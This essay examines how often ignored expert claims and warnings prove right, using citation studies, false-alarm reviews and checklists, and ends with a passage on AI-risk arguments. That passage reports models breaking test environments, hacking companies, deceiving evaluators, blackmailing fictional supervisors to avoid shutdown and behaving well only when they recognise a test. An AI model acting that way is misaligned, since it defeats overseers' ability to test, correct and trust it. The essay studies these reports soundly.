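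A paper that gets almost no citations for years and then a great many looks like a neglected discovery. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), Glänzel and Garfield searched about 450,000 papers published in 1980 for this pattern and found it in 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000.

In an earlier study, *Better late than never*, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs counted a paper if it had at most one citation in its first three years but by 2000 had at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. When they required at most two citations in the first five years, only 16 papers were left.

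The rate of 1.3 in 10,000 is too low for neglected claims because it counts all 450,000 papers, most of which were not neglected. About 40 percent of the papers, or 180,000, had no citations after three years. The 60 late successes came from a group at least that large, so a neglected paper had at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of becoming prominent.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers and concluded that late recognition is "far from exceptional". A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that scientists overlook for years and then suddenly cite heavily. For each paper, Ke and colleagues drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the paper fell short of the line along the way:

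B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received at age t, ℓₜ is the height of the line at that age, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. Suppose a paper gets no citations until its peak of 20 at age ten. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18, or 90. A paper that peaks a year after publication scores 0. In their data, a score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1 percent.

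Ke and colleagues found that the scores fall off smoothly, with no gap between ordinary papers and neglected ones. They did not estimate how many papers science neglects, and their method can't supply a figure, because the count depends on where someone draws the line. The top 1 percent of their papers is more than 220,000, while the top 1,000 is about 1 in 22,000. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) also describes a continuous range from mild to extreme cases, and cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of recognition drops quickly the longer it goes almost uncited. Glänzel and Garfield found few papers above the strict threshold they chose, which hardly conflicts with Ke and colleagues' result that any threshold is arbitrary.

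Luck may explain mild cases of late recognition but not extreme ones. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose their references partly at random, and a few papers become famous after ten years of little attention. But when Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among real physics papers, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 with its actual citations.

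### Why late citation is different from neglect of a true claim

Most of the papers at the top of Ke and colleagues' ranking describe methods that became useful later, and nobody had to overcome hostile experts to get them accepted. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines to data rose sharply from around 2002, and citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide did so from 2007, when many laboratories wanted to make graphene. For about four in five of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields.

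Irving Langmuir's 1916 paper on solids is also near the top, although chemists preferred his theory of adsorption to Polanyi's for decades. So is a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Physicists did not ignore it; Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Later experiments ruled out the kind of theory the three physicists hoped for, so the paper became famous partly for an argument whose conclusion most physicists reject.

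Gaps in the citation databases also make some papers look neglected when they were not. Glänzel and colleagues examined 15 of the 60 papers in their study and found that psychologists had cited one heavily since 1981 in journals that the science index did not cover. Most of the authors they checked had also written papers that others cited at the usual speed, so their work was not ignored in general.

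Citation counts can also miss true claims that scientists ignored. Ke and colleagues left out the 12.8 million papers in their database that nobody had cited, more than a third of the total. If someone else makes the same discovery later, scientists may cite only the second person, just as surgeons could credit Lister for antiseptic methods without mentioning Semmelweis. Citation counts also miss people such as John Lykoudis, who could not get his ulcer treatment into a major journal. *Forsaking your own* (2025), a study of Garfield's papers on delayed recognition, reports that those papers were slow to gain recognition.

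### Ten celebrated mavericks

Another approach is to check whether experts really shut out the people whom popular writers call vindicated. Scott Alexander did this in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, on Slate Star Codex, for the first ten entries on a widely shared list of ridiculed scientists.

| Scientist | Claim or invention | Time to acceptance | Did the story fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
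| Svante Arrhenius | Dissolved salts form charged atoms | Top chemists were interested at once | No |
| Hannes Alfvén | Plasma shapes space as much as gravity does | About 30 years | Yes |
| John Baird | Television | Within a year | No |
| Robert Bakker | Warm-blooded dinosaurs | About 7 years | No |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | Transistor | No ridicule | No |
| J Harlen Bretz | A huge flood carved eastern Washington | Decades | Yes |
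| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | Heavy stars collapse | Decades, though he won honours meanwhile | Half |
| Ernst Chladni | Meteorites come from space | About 10 years | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson | Structure of DNA | No ridicule | No |
| Christian Doppler | Motion changes the frequency of waves | 3 years to a successful test | No |

Alexander concluded that only a third of them fit the pattern. He thought the typical wait was perhaps ten years, and very rarely as long as thirty.

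He may have been a little too generous to the mainstream. He gave Chandrasekhar half a point for having a distinguished career, but what matters here is the fate of the claim, which astronomers set aside for decades. The 1845 test of Doppler's theory used a trumpet on a train, but the list's complaint was about the reception of his theory of light, which, according to the list, astronomers confirmed in 1868. Ten entries are also very few, so a result of about three in ten could easily arise if the true share were 15 percent or 50 percent.

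Alexander's check is still useful evidence against the popular story, because it shows that even on a list of supposed martyrs, most people's colleagues came to agree with them fairly quickly. It can't show how often neglected claims prove right, though, because everyone on the list was right.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Lists of neglected claims favour those that proved right, and even readers who know this can't correct for it. Suppose experts in one field leave 10,000 claims unanswered, of which 20 are true, and experts in a second field leave 200 unanswered, of which 20 are also true. A writer in each field finds 15 of the true claims and publishes a list of them. The two lists are the same length, so readers can't tell from them that 0.2% of the unanswered claims were true in the first field and 10% in the second.

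Each list has 15 scientists whom the experts ignored and who were right. But an unanswered claim has a 0.2 percent chance of being true in the first field and a 10 percent chance in the second, and a reader who knows only the lists can't tell which field is which. Listing all 20 true claims from each field wouldn't help, because the fields differ only in how many false claims they have.

A random sample would distinguish the two fields. If someone drew 100 unanswered claims from the first field, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of them was true, whereas about ten of 100 claims from the second field would be true. Nobody seems to have taken such a sample of real claims. A researcher would have to choose the claims before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every fiftieth unorthodox paper that a journal rejected in 1980 and then finding out what became of the idea.

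### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to count the opposite mistake, in which governments acted on a warning that proved wrong. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (defined as 67 to 95 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk.

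Only four of the 88 passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus to destroy much of the harvest again, but the damage was far smaller than it feared. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that scientists now think doesn't apply to people. Regulators were also reluctant for many years to let companies sterilise food with radiation.

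The fourth was the swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died, from a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate everyone in the country, but stopped after about 40 million people because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness. The warning was the majority view, and the experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for the campaign. The minority who doubted it included an adviser who had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread.

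Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the other cases as real risks, among them acid rain and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. They thought the evidence was still unsettled in 32. Another 11 had caused alarm but had not led to regulation. In seven, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in six the difficulty was that reducing one danger would increase another.

The Scientific Alliance, which thinks Europe has become too cautious, objects in a critique on Cambridge Network that this definition excludes any alarm on which regulators did not act. The objection is right, as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism shows. The claim was false and led some parents to refuse the vaccine for their children, but it does not count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The Alliance wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence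 on MMR and autism unsettled, when they had listed it as an unregulated alarm. The 88 cases also leave out alarms that have been forgotten.

The total also depends heavily on the doubtful cases. If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 47 false alarms instead of four, or more than half the list. That would be an overcount, since some of the unregulated alarms were about real harm, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that real false positives are rare compared with false negatives. Their evidence doesn't support that comparison, because they searched systematically for false positives but took the false negatives from a collection that editors had picked by hand.

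Still, many of the 88 came from books by people who thought governments regulated too much and who presumably chose their best examples. If 28 of the 88 turned out to be real risks, warnings that persuade a government to act must be right fairly often. We can infer little from this about the warnings governments ignore, because officials had presumably discarded many weak warnings before acting on these.

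### Warnings that failed

The best-known failed warning of the last century is probably *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did kill several million people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and food production per person rose. Birth rates later fell in most countries, but even if people were heeding the warning, smaller families could not have prevented a famine due within ten years, because most of the people who would need the food were already alive. Farmers prevented it by planting new high-yielding wheat and rice that plant breeders had begun developing before the book appeared.

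Iben Browning's warning is a better example of expert neglect. Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in biology, announced a 50 percent chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 3 December 1990, when the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon would be strong. Most seismologists thought this too silly to answer, but by the autumn people were buying earthquake insurance and schools were planning to close. In October a panel of seismologists finally published an evaluation, which found that Browning's method did no better than guessing. No major earthquake occurred in the predicted period.

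The quiet day was weak evidence against Browning, since he had given the earthquake only an even chance. The panel's check of his record provided much stronger evidence. His supporters said he had predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but according to a transcript he had only said that there would probably be earthquakes somewhere in the world around that date. His figure was also far higher than history suggested. If large earthquakes struck New Madrid once a century, the chance of one in any five days would be about 1 in 7,300. Seismologists had been right to ignore the argument, but they could have prevented much of the alarm if they had explained why a year earlier.

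### Prevention or false alarm

The Y2K problem is harder to classify. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the first "Late lessons" project mentioned Y2K as a possible false alarm to examine later. Hansen and Tickner's list doesn't include it because they looked only at health and the environment.

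The narrow Y2K warning, that programs would mishandle the year 2000, was true, since programmers found and fixed many such errors. The broader warning, that power, banking and transport would fail together without repairs, is still disputed. A quiet New Year in a country that had made the repairs is almost no evidence against the broader warning. If that warning had an even chance of being true, and repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing the failures, the quiet New Year would lower the warning's chance of being true only to about 47 percent.

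Countries that did little are more informative. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and also had few problems. If a true warning meant that such a country had only a 20 percent chance of having few problems, the probability that the warning was true falls from 50 to about 17 percent. But the 20 percent is probably too low, because these countries depended less on old computers and used some imported software that foreign companies had already repaired. The broad warning was probably exaggerated, but it is hard to say by how much.

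It is easier to tell that the swine flu warning was wrong, because the virus did not return anywhere in the world that winter, even where nobody had received the vaccine. So the vaccine can't explain why the epidemic never came. The ozone warning was clearly right, since chemists measured the damage while it was happening.

*Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay defending warnings about AI, lists doomsday predictions that many leading experts supported. It classes the ozone hole and nuclear war as "true, but averted", climate change as probably true, and a Malthusian population crisis as false. Co-author Will Petillo says he wrote the list from memory. "True, but averted" is a fair description of the ozone hole, but nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war or how much the warnings helped prevent it. Anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen could claim that it was averted,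 and admirers of Paul Ehrlich, who predicted a population crisis, sometimes do.

### The range the evidence allows

The citation studies suggest that at most 1 in 3,000 neglected papers became prominent. Even if citation counts missed nine out of ten of the important ones, the rate would be only 1 in 300. These rates measure importance rather than truth, since most uncited papers are probably correct, or nearly so, but of little interest. A startling claim that experts ignore would be important if it were true, so 1 in 300 is a reasonable low estimate of the chance that it is right.

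Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 alarms they reviewed to be real risks. Neglected warnings are probably right less often, because no regulator has found them convincing enough to act on, though engineers' warnings about their own equipment may well be right more than a third of the time.

That leaves a range from about 0.3 to 30 percent, which is too wide to settle many arguments. It includes the 2 percent used in the earlier examples, but also figures ten times higher and several times lower, and none of these studies gives a reason to prefer one over another. On the earlier estimates, experts' silence might halve the odds that a claim is true or raise them by a fifth, whereas the choice of comparison group can change them a hundredfold. Someone deciding whether to believe an unanswered warning will therefore usually learn more by asking what kind of warning it is than why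 nobody replied.

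## Which features separated true warnings from false ones

Classifying a warning helps only if true and false warnings differ in some way that people can see beforehand. Seventeen cases allow a rough comparison. Six warnings proved true, four proved false, and the other seven cases are discovery claims, two of them true. The table's last column gives the time from the claim until most of the field had accepted or dropped it.

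| Claim | Response | Cheap decisive test | Mechanism offered | Claimant | What the mainstream stood to lose | Outcome | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever, 1847 | Rejected, ignored | Yes | Yes, partly wrong | Junior obstetrician | Reputation | True | About 35 years |
| Asbestosis, 1898 | Ignored | Yes | Yes | Factory inspector | Owners' profits | True | 32 years |
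| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Rejected | No | Yes | Leading toxicologist | Makers' income | True | About 55 years |
| CFCs, 1974 | Tested | No | Yes, incomplete | Chemists | Makers' sales | True | 13 years |
| *Challenger*, 1985 | Rejected | Yes | Yes | Engineers on the booster | Launch schedule | True | 6 months |
| Fukushima, 2001 | Rejected, deferred | Partly | Yes | Geologists | Cost of defences | True | 10 years |
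| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | Refuted | No, only a calculation | Yes | Leading physicist | The bomb project | False | About 4 years |
| Polywater in the oceans, 1969 | Refuted | Yes | Yes | College scientist | Little | False | 1 to 4 years |
| New Madrid earthquake, 1990 | Ignored, then refuted | Yes | Yes | Biologist | Little | False | About 1 year |
| Collider disaster, 1999 | Refuted | No, only a calculation | Yes | Mixed | New colliders | False | 9 years |
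| Continental drift, 1912 | Rejected | No | Yes, wrong | Meteorologist | Methods and theories | True | About 55 years |
| Ulcer bacteria, 1983 | Rejected, then tested | No, a clinical trial | Yes | Hospital doctors | Standard treatment | True | About 10 years |
| N-rays, 1903 | Refuted | Yes | No | Respected physicist | Little | False | 18 months |
| Polywater, 1960s | Refuted | No | Yes | Leading chemist | Little | False | About 9 years |
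| OPERA neutrinos, 2011 | Refuted | Yes, at one site | No | Particle physicists | Relativity | False | Under 1 year |
| LK-99, 2023 | Refuted | Yes | Tentative | Materials researchers | Little | False | Under 4 weeks |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Rejected, then ignored | Disputed | No | Leading electrochemist | Nuclear theory | Not vindicated | Disputed after 37 years |

Some of these entries hide disagreement within a field, such as the mixed response to Semmelweis.

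### What the columns sort

Experts refuted eight of the nine failed claims, but that doesn't help someone judge a claim that nobody has answered. Of the eight claims that experts ignored or rejected without refuting, seven proved true. These cases are not a random sample, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for a new claim.

Having a cheap test did little to separate true claims from false ones, since three of the eight true claims had one and so did five of the nine others. But a cheap test did settle claims faster, provided someone ran it. The claims about N-rays, OPERA's neutrinos, LK-99 and New Madrid all collapsed within two years. Those about childbed fever and asbestosis took more than 30 years to settle, even though the tests were cheap, because the people who held the records didn't look or didn't want to.

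In all six true warnings, somebody with power over the response stood to lose money, time or reputation. Knowing who stands to lose helps to predict a delay but hardly helps to predict who is right, because the false warnings about the bomb and the colliders also threatened expensive projects. Niklas Juth, a medical ethicist who co-wrote the 2025 study of Semmelweis's early publications, puts much of the resistance to Semmelweis down to rank. In Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025), he calls it "eminence-based, rather than evidence-based". He is probably right about some of the doctors, although others had reasonable objections at first. But eminent doctors would have resented a false accusation just as much.

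Fame wasn't a reliable sign either. Blondlot, Deryagin, Teller and Fleischmann were all distinguished scientists who turned out to be wrong. Working directly on the hazard was a better sign. The people who gave the six true warnings had all studied the danger or something very close to it, while Browning, who wrongly predicted an earthquake, was a biologist. Teller is the clearest exception, since he was wrong despite knowing as much about fusion as almost anyone. Among the discovery claims, Wegener is the opposite exception, since he was right about continental drift without being a geologist.

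### Claims without a mechanism

Many people think a claim is probably false if nobody can explain how it would work. According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, textbooks usually say scientists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift because nobody could explain how continents would move.

All eight true claims came with a mechanism, but so did six of the nine false ones. The three false claims without a mechanism were N-rays, OPERA's neutrinos and cold fusion. If mechanisms had nothing to do with truth, three claims picked at random from the 17 would all be false about one time in eight. This slightly supports the common belief that a mechanism helps separate true claims from false ones. Having a mechanism is even weaker evidence that a claim is true, since Browning's false claim relied on the tides and Teller's on a chain reaction.

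Some of the true claims, including Wegener's and Semmelweis's, also came with faulty mechanisms, so refuting the mechanism does not refute the claim.

A mechanism is most useful when it predicts something else people can look for, such as the chlorine monoxide that supported the CFC warning or the radiation missing from Fleischmann and Pons's jar.

### Langmuir's signs of pathological science

In December 1953, Irving Langmuir, the chemist whose account of adsorption overshadowed Polanyi's, gave a talk on "the science of things that aren't so" at a General Electric laboratory. He never published it, but his colleague Robert Hall transcribed a recording, and the company issued the transcript as Langmuir's *Pathological Science* (1968). Physics Today printed it as Langmuir and Hall's *Pathological Science* (1989), about six months after the cold fusion announcement.

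Langmuir began with an experiment at Columbia University, where Bergen Davis and a colleague named Barnes reported in 1929 that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes counted the particles as flashes on a screen in a dark room. Langmuir visited and had the assistant change the voltage without telling Barnes. Barnes got about half of the next twelve readings right, as someone guessing would, and immediately blamed the errors on gas in the tube. Langmuir thought Barnes was completely honest. In 1931 Davis and Barnes reported that they could not reproduce the effect.

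From this and similar cases Langmuir drew six signs:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause doesn't increase it.
2. The effect stays near the limit of what anyone can detect, or takes a great many measurements to show.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
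6. Supporters grow to about half of those involved and then dwindle to almost none.

N-rays fit all six items on Langmuir's list. Blondlot thought a brick left in the sun gave off the rays, but ten bricks worked no better than one. Observers had to judge a glow they could barely see, yet he measured positions to a tenth of a millimetre with slits two millimetres wide. When Wood asked how that was possible, Blondlot replied that N-rays didn't follow the ordinary laws of science. He blamed the doubters' eyesight, and at one time about half the published papers supported him. But this is a weak test of the list, because Langmuir had N-rays in mind when he wrote it.

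Semmelweis is a better test, and a hostile colleague could have found two or three of the signs in his work. Levy thought the trace of matter under a fingernail was too small to kill, which resembles the first sign. But women who had long labours, and so more examinations, died more often, so the effect did grow with the cause. His claim of a single cause contradicted what doctors believed about disease. When deaths rose again in the autumn of 1847, he twice named a new source of infection. A critic might have called these excuses, although each led to a new precaution that the clinic could try.

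Semmelweis's warning clearly had the second sign, because deaths fell so far that anyone could notice. But some real effects are small. The effect of lead that Needleman found on children's intelligence scores would be too small to notice in any one child.

Christopher Cooper made a broader objection in *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* (1990), a set of letters to Physics Today. He wrote that critics could have used Langmuir's signs against every controversial experiment he could think of, whichever way it had turned out. All scientists defend their theories with improvised explanations, he wrote, and a theory that contradicts experience may be revolutionary. He thought only the first sign was useful for diagnosis on its own, and only as a reason to look harder. In the same letters, Peter Sturrock of Stanford pointed out that extrasensory perception, which Langmuir also discussed,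 lacks the third and sixth signs.

Cooper thought the underlying fault was biased measurement, which scientists could prevent by taking readings without knowing what result to expect. This is good advice, but one blind test may not be enough. Langmuir described a physicist named Allison, who claimed to identify chemicals by a magnetic method. Colleagues gave Allison 20 or 30 secretly labelled solutions, and he identified them all. The chemist Wendell Latimer also used the method successfully, but later could never make it work again.

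### The Cassandra Coefficient

Langmuir's signs apply to discovery claims. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, drew up a checklist for warnings in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", is based on seven cases: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of ISIS, Fukushima, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, a mine disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

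The checklist has 24 factors in four groups, and users score them high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017).

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Someone could act on it; nothing like it has happened before; experts wrongly agree that the risk is low; its size overwhelms people; it sounds like science fiction; it is too obvious to notice |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; their agenda is full; they don't understand the science; they dislike the only remedy; they lack courage; they settle for token measures; they can't pick out the unusual warning |
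| The warner | Is a proven expert; relies on data; thinks unconventionally; questions accepted views; feels responsible; is anxious; puts people off |
| The critics | They want more certainty; they have a personal or professional stake; they lack expertise; they say now is not the time |

Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, stresses that Clarke and Eddy offer their criteria as an aid to judgment, not a formula. Clarke told Big Think that the warner matters most, and that true Cassandras are internationally recognised experts who rely on data and have typically never predicted a disaster before. He also asks whether critics dispute the warner's data or dismiss the warning out of hand. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he adds that Cassandras often say they asked other experts to prove them wrong, and nobody could.

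Clarke's question about the critics is useful because it separates refuted warnings from ignored ones. His description of the warner fits the six true warnings less well. Semmelweis was a junior doctor, Lucy Deane was a factory inspector, and Roger Boisjoly was a company engineer, so none of them was an internationally recognised expert, as Teller was. A past warning need not count against someone. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke presents the climate scientist James Hansen as a likely Cassandra on rising seas partly because his 1988 warning about global warming proved right.

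The larger problem is that most of the factors help explain why people ignore a warning, whether or not it is true. Officials may also have full agendas when a false warning reaches them. A warning of an alien invasion would score high for being unprecedented, describing a huge threat and sounding like science fiction. And nobody can know that experts "wrongly" agree until the warning has proved true.

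Bayesian Investor's *Book review* applied the coefficient to the warnings about Madoff, who paid his investors "profits" out of other investors' money. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, took his calculations to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times. The reviewer thought ten of the 24 factors supported the warning, eight clearly didn't, and six were unclear. The factors about the warner scored high, those about the decision-makers moderate, and those about the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the coefficient would have led him to give the warnings "somewhat low priority".

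This result is awkward because Clarke and Eddy used Madoff as one of the cases to build the coefficient. However, it is one blogger's scoring, and he expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of it. Scores vary a great deal between people. Clarke and Eddy present Joe Weiss as the Cassandra on cyberattacks against industrial equipment. On Control Global, Weiss compared his ratings of that danger with those of another specialist, Dale Peterson. They agreed on only four of the 17 factors they both scored, and Weiss rated the other 13 higher.

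### A checklist built from successes

The main criticism of the coefficient is that all seven of the original warnings came true. Suppose that all seven warners were experts who relied on data. The usefulness of that trait for identifying true warnings would depend on how many false warners shared it. If 80 percent did, the trait would raise the chance that a warning is true from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent, but if 10 percent did, the chance would rise to about 17 percent. Clarke and Eddy's cases can't show what the percentage is. Bayesian Investor notes that the book gives little attention to failed warnings such as Y2K and *The Population Bomb*. The reviewer, who picks stocks for a living, ignores most warnings about particular companies because he sees too little difference between those that prove right and those that don't.

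Clarke and Eddy also applied the coefficient to seven dangers that had not yet happened, including pandemics and artificial intelligence. The severe pandemic of 2020 counts only modestly in their favour, because many specialists had expected one sooner or later.

### What people could have seen at the time

The clearest difference among the ten warnings compared is that people who gave true ones could usually point to damage that had already happened. Semmelweis had his death counts, Deane had injured workers, Hamilton had the poisoned men in New Jersey, Boisjoly had scorched seals, and the Japanese geologists had sand from earlier tsunamis. None of the four false warnings had comparable evidence. If past damage were unrelated to whether a warning was true, the chance that all five warnings with such evidence would be among the six true ones is about 1 in 42.

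That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the feature was chosen after the outcomes were known. The swine flu and saccharin warnings also weaken the pattern, because both proved wrong even though a soldier had died and rats had developed cancer. With those two added, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. The CFC warning is an exception in the other direction. It proved right, although Molina and Rowland gave it 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

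Withholding evidence is another sign that a side is wrong. Blondlot refused the test with sealed boxes, and Rossi wouldn't let scientists open his reactor. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress Doll's findings on lung cancer, and TEPCO took almost three years to give regulators its tsunami estimate. All four were wrong about the danger or the discovery. The US government also kept the report on igniting the atmosphere secret, but it did so for military reasons, and the report was right.

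While these disputes were still going on, an outsider could have checked whether the hazard had already caused damage, whether evidence was being withheld, whether a cheap test existed, and whether anyone had direct experience of the hazard, but nobody could have checked whether the consensus was wrong or whether the number of supporters would shrink.

Any one sign has only a modest effect. With swine flu and saccharin included, past damage appears in five of the six true warnings and two of the six false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A ratio of that size would raise a warning's chance of being true from 2 percent to about 5 percent. A different dozen cases could easily give a different ratio.

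## What the cases imply for AI risk arguments that go unanswered

In 2010 it was fair to complain that experts ignored the argument that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. By late 2026 prominent scientists were debating it in public, although some steps in the argument had still received few careful replies.

### From near silence to open dispute

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that if people built intelligent machines they should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". Few computer scientists discussed this in print for the next 60 years. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, because several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment. Researchers dismissed outsiders who raised the danger as ignorant, though Krueger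 found that many of his own colleagues did not know the arguments. If he is right, the early silence was almost no evidence against Turing's warning, because researchers who didn't know the argument couldn't have found a flaw in it.

AI risk reached a wider audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In a 2017 commentary for GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, and compared him with the engineers who warned about *Challenger*. The comparison was loose, because those engineers had designed the seals and seen them damaged, whereas nobody had built the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared. He told Clarke and Eddy that it might be five, 40 or 60 years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to prepare.

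In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Soon afterwards leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* answered with the editorial that told readers to stop talking about doomsday. In his reply, Price accepted that both sides included major figures but denied that they had equal burdens of proof. Wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, so he thought experts who dismissed it should first show that they had allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the pause letter as revealing an identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future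 ones. In such a conflict, readers may learn mainly which side a reply's author is on.

Longer replies came in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to both admiring and scornful reviews. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger seriously, objected that the pair relied too much on a comparison with evolution and assumed that AI would go suddenly from too weak to be dangerous to too strong to stop. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it by ordinary means.

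In 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the industry. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper published on 28 September by 22 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

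The critics have also replied at length. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, declined a public debate with Scott Alexander in autumn 2026 and exchanged open letters with him instead. Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

Careful replies are still scarce in the journals. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed papers about existential risk and AI. They found 188 after removing duplicates, and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with the subject. Only a few disputed the premises, and almost none considered the chips, money or politics that AI depends on. The search ended before the exchanges of 2025 and 2026, and it would have missed much of the research AI scientists publish as preprints. Bareis and colleagues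 criticize the whole literature and give reasons for rejecting the argument, but they don't claim to refute it, because they hold that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument for AI risk usually combines three claims:

- the disobedience claim, that present AI systems sometimes act against their instructions;
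- the automation claim, that AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI;
- the control claim, that people could not control a system far more capable than themselves.

Someone can accept the first two claims and deny the control claim, so it matters which claim a reply addresses. The first of Pinker's four objections in his open letter was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. Both men are arguing about how capable AI will become, and people might still be able to control it even if Pinker is entirely wrong on that point.

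### Systems that disobey

The disobedience claim has drawn responses because laboratories can test it and have done so. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions advanced models that violated instructions during testing, and some that broke out of their test environments and hacked real companies. In controlled simulations, models have tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down.

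The nearest historical case to AI risk is *Challenger*. In both cases, people who worked on the technology had evidence of a fault before any disaster. But the scorched seals and the explosion were the same failure in different degrees, while a model that breaks rules during a test may or may not have the same fault as one that would take power from people. NASA also flew the same booster design repeatedly, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so a record of a model's behaviour goes out of date quickly. Price notes that NASA and Thiokol had officials whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, though they did it badly, and that AI had no equivalent when he wrote in 2023. The United States now has a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release.

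Nobody has answered the question of how much a clean test result would mean. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being disobedient in ways that matter. An obedient model always passes the test, and a disobedient one recognises the test and behaves well 80 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is disobedient falls only to about 17 percent.

Polanyi could have cited this research as normal science, since specialists are measuring the behaviour and publishing what they find. Price would find no reputation trap here. On the view that silence depends on circumstances, the missing replies concern one inference, that models will behave in the world as they do in tests, and nobody has yet built a test good enough to settle it.

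### AI that does AI research

Outsiders can measure part of the automation claim, but GovAI's summary relies on figures from the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The paper warns of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better systems, which do the same in turn, until years of progress take months. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions.

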